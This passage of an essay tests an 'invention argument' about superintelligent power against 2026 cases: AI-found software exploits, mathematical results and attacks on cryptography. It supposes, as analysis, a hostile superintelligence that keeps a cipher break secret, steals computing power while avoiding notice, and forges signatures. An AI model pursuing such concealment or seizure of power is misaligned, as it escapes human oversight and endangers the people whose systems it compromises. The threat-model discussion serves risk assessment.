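Technical skill can also make deception easier. Mythos Preview found a flaw, which the maintainers have since fixed, that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate. The attacker could have deceived visitors without any special talent for persuasion.

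An attacker who breaks into a computer to get money or cooperation will often still have to deal with people, though one who only wants to copy or destroy data may not. In one case at a bank in Project Glasswing, a criminal broke into a customer's email account, then made fake phone calls to get the bank to send $1.5 million. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer.

### The four questions

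An attacker can find many flaws just by reading code, and Mythos Preview found nearly all of Anthropic's early examples without human guidance. No other case so far has let an inventor do this much by thought alone. The main remaining uncertainties are how a particular target is set up and who is watching it.

Testing was not a major obstacle either. Mythos Preview built its exploits in hours rather than months, and it could check itself whether each one worked. Testing is harder on equipment that an attacker cannot copy, such as a power station, where a failed test might also alert the operators.

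Developing an exploit cost about $2,000 in the Windows experiment. That excludes the cost of developing the AI model, but a superintelligence would already exist. Its main expense would be computing power, which it could rent, or steal at the risk of being noticed.

Forecasting and persuasion mattered more for defenders than for attackers. An attacker has to guess how long a flaw will stay unpatched and whether anyone will detect the intrusion, but can often try another target if the guess is wrong. Defenders have to decide which of thousands of flaws to fix first, persuade busy volunteers to fix them, and then get millions of people to install the updates.

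## Mathematics and cryptography in 2026: invention without a laboratory

A software attacker still has to run an exploit to see whether it works, but a mathematician's invention is a proof, and a proof-checking program such as Lean can verify every step. The need for experiments should therefore hardly slow invention in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems did solve several mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades.

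Most of these discoveries have changed little outside mathematics so far. Sometimes a proven limit rules out a much better method, sometimes the gain is too small to notice, and sometimes nobody has the hardware to use the discovery. Some unpublished discoveries about widely used ciphers may be exceptions.

### Matrix multiplication and its proven limit

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. If both have *n* rows and *n* columns, the answer has *n*² entries. The ordinary method uses *n* multiplications for each entry, so it needs *n*³ in total.

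According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes at least eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. His method also works on large matrices cut into four blocks. Doubling the size then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work for *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as about *n*^2.81. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because any method has to produce *n*² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

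The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI proved this in two steps, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October it published a proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable. Several mathematicians then found their own proofs, and Shpilka (2026) set out the method in full in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI published a 111-page proof that no method can have a lower exponent. It shows that anyone with a better method could repeatedly shrink certain networks of calculations until they were smaller than another theorem allows.

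| Method | Exponent | Increase in work when *n* doubles | Multiplications for *n* = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 8 times | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times | 170 billion |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.37 | 5.2 times | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times | 1 billion |

For *n* = 10,000, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of multiplications to about a third. But this comparison ignores the constant factor. A method with exponent 2.25 might need 5*n*^2.25 multiplications or 5,000*n*^2.25. If the new method's constant were ten times the old one's, it would be slower for *n* = 10,000 and would catch up only at about 200 million rows. Storing one matrix of that size would take roughly 370,000 one-terabyte disks. Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing.

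The AI's proof also gives a limit for every matrix size. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for *n* = 10,000. The ordinary method uses a trillion, so no inventor, however intelligent, could improve on it by more than a factor of 2,000. Writers such as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasting has a similar limit, but nobody knows where it is.

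A proven limit applies only to the exact problem in the theorem. An engineer can still use faster chips, accept an approximate answer or skip the parts of the answer that nobody needs. Similarly, a pinball player can keep the ball away from the disks instead of predicting how it will bounce.

### 3SUM and shortest paths: a deep result with a tiny gain

Another discovery of 2026 depended on skipping unneeded parts of a matrix product. It concerns two problems that computer science students learn early. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two of *n* places on a map, and the textbook methods take about *n*³ steps.

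Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, so researchers adopted the working assumption that nobody could lower either exponent, and used it to explain why many other problems seemed equally hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that the assumption was false in both cases. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude also checked the main results in Lean.

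Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both 3SUM and shortest paths into a search for triangles in a network. They meant this as evidence that finding the triangles was hard, because a fast method would also solve those two problems quickly. Claude found a fast method for networks of a suitable shape, so the earlier conversions now give faster ways to solve 3SUM and shortest paths. The method treats the search as a matrix multiplication in which only some entries matter, and finds those entries in less time than it would take to write down the whole product.

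The new algorithm builds on a method from 1982 and an algebraic identity from 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The main components had been available for more than forty years, and combining them required no experiment. This is good evidence for the invention argument's premise that greater ability continues to produce better results in technical work.

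The practical gain is almost nothing.

| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | Saving at a large size, ignoring constants | Size at which the work halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.6% for a billion numbers | About 10³⁷⁶ numbers |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 3 | 2.9995 | 0.7% for a million places | About 10⁶⁰² places |

Alman and Vassilevska Williams also give randomised versions with exponents of 1.998 and 2.998, but even these would halve the work only at an input size of about 10¹⁵⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. At realistic sizes, the previous record algorithm for shortest paths may well be faster. It reduces the work by a factor that grows more slowly in the long run but would already be about 20 for a million places, if the unknown constant in its formula is 1.

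Later work may lower the exponents much further, as happened with matrix multiplication after Strassen. The known lower bounds for these two problems don't rule this out, because they cover only restricted kinds of algorithm. But so far, an AI that kept the discovery secret would have gained no useful advantage from it.

### An attack that needs a quantum computer

Codebreaking is the area where a mathematical discovery could most easily become a weapon. Encryption relies on problems that are easy to create and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. Nobody has proved that the problems behind today's standard ciphers are hard, so a cleverer attacker faces no proven limit like the one for matrix multiplication.

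Cryptographers know that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, because it could do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers. Nobody has built one large enough. The US standards agency NIST has already chosen replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Most web browsers already support ML-KEM, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

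Both replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest to a given spot, which is very hard in so many dimensions. The standards use structured lattices, whose extra patterns make them more efficient but may help an attacker.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm that exploits those patterns. The computation needed for earlier attacks grew exponentially with the size *n* of each structured part. For the new attack, it grows roughly like *n* to the power of log *n*, which is far slower for large *n*.

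At the sizes people use, the new attack is much worse than the old ones. For example, with made-up constants, an old attack might take 2^(*n*/2) steps and a new one 2^(16(log₂ *n*)²).

| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁷⁰⁴ steps |

The new attack is better than the old one only at sizes where neither is practical. Ryan notes that the standards use sizes from 256 to 1,024. A panel of cryptographers reviewed the work and estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the real attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The stronger versions increase the number of structured parts, not their size, so they do not grow in the way that most favours the attack. The panel concluded that the attack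 falls far short of breaking the standards. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

The attack would also require a very large quantum computer. A superintelligence could help design one, but somebody would have to make the parts, test them and correct their errors. The discovery needed no laboratory, but using it would involve the same kinds of development costs and test cycles as the earlier cases.

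The other three papers strengthen the case for lattice cryptography. CIRG regards Anthropic's findings as meaningful evidence that systems based on unstructured lattices, which lack the extra patterns, can resist quantum computers. Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Invention can therefore help defenders even if no one builds a countermeasure.

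But security proofs of this kind usually show only that breaking a cipher is at least as hard as some other problem, and that problem may prove easier than people thought, as 3SUM did. CIRG mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, and that this slightly improved ordinary computers' attacks on structured lattices. The panel expects the quantum attack to improve too. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems.

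### A break that worked within hours

A mathematical result sometimes leads almost directly to a working attack. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. An Anthropic researcher had developed the attack with Claude Mythos Preview. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message, so anyone who can forge one can impersonate the sender. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model recovered enough information to forge signatures for two challenge keys in a few hours on one server. A separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack the same scheme by a different method.

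HAWK was only a candidate, so the attack endangered nobody. If it had been in use, the attacker would have needed no factory, quantum computer or helper.

In the same release, Anthropic described a much less useful advance against AES, the standard cipher for stored files and internet traffic. The version of AES in question scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on a weakened version with seven. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it is still impossible to carry out because the attacker would first have to get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choosing encrypted. At a trillion messages a second, that would take more than a trillion years.

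### The unpublished discoveries

Defenders of the invention argument can reply that one unforeseen break of a cipher in use would be enough, even alongside hundreds of harmless theorems, because it would matter as soon as somebody had it. Events at the start of December made this reply much harder to dismiss.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

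Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's work on lattices. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the affected algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

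Everything more specific is inference or rumour. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect many websites and cryptocurrencies, are probably much weaker than people believed. The NSA told operators to look for systems that use them, but accepted larger curves and RSA, another common method, as temporary substitutes. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without better quantum computers. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not say anyone has weakened these curves, and that US national security systems were not supposed to use them anyway. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

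*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes a rumour that a new algorithm reduces the security of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to about 85. Each bit doubles the work of an attack, so the algorithm would cut that work by a factor of several trillion. Cook roughly estimates that an attack would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion. If he is right, a government could afford to break a few important keys, but a criminal could not profitably break the key to an ordinary bank account.

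Close to that threshold, a modest further improvement could matter more than all the earlier ones. If an attack costs $100 million, removing another ten bits of security would cut the cost to about $100,000. The returns to intelligence would then rise sharply, because thousands of people could afford an attack that only a few governments could before. Some keys are already worth $100 million to an attacker, such as one used to sign software updates for millions of computers.

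Breaking a cipher would also be an unusually direct substitute for forecasting and persuasion. Outsiders can only estimate the chance that a company will approve a merger, but someone who can read the directors' messages may already know the decision. A forged digital signature can get a computer to accept an instruction without anyone persuading its owner.

Defenders have a head start against this threat. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. Cook notes that if the rumour is true, 384-bit curves would restore the old level of security. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cryptographic agility* also advises organisations to make such agility (the ability to replace one cipher with another quickly) part of their preparations.

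But replacing ciphers everywhere will take years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish. Soghoian warns that a rushed change could take important systems down. A new cipher also cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

The reply is therefore right that a single break could give whoever held it real power without a laboratory. The events of December are weaker evidence that it would give decisive power. The companies told the government what they had found, and officials did not expect widespread attacks. A hostile superintelligence would have kept the discovery to itself, so defenders would have had no warning and less reason to hurry. But unless the attack needed little computing power, the superintelligence would still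 have had to find enough of it and choose its targets carefully.

### The four questions

Nearly everything in these cases came from thought alone. The AI systems built on earlier mathematics but did not need new measurements of the world. The invention argument is strongest here, especially where an AI found something in published work that experts had missed for decades.

Testing mostly meant checking proofs, and Lean can do much of that. People have to read the proofs that nobody has written in a form Lean can check, which is slower. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that researchers spent weeks validating the HAWK and AES findings. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which it had checked with Lean, after a sign error came to light. An attacker can often skip this work by running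 the attack and seeing whether it recovers the key.

Development costs varied more here than in any other case. The HAWK attack needed one server for a few hours, while the rumoured attack on elliptic curves would cost millions of dollars. The lattice attack would need a quantum computer that nobody knows how to build. The matrix and 3SUM results would cost little to turn into programs, but few people would have a reason to use them.

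**Forecasting and persuasion** played little part in the discoveries, but it was hard to foresee which of them would be dangerous. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using AI on problems whose solution might break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". An attacker who could break encryption with little computing power would need to persuade almost nobody. If the method needed a great deal of computing power, an attacker who didn't already control enough machines would have to buy computing time, steal it or talk somebody into providing it.
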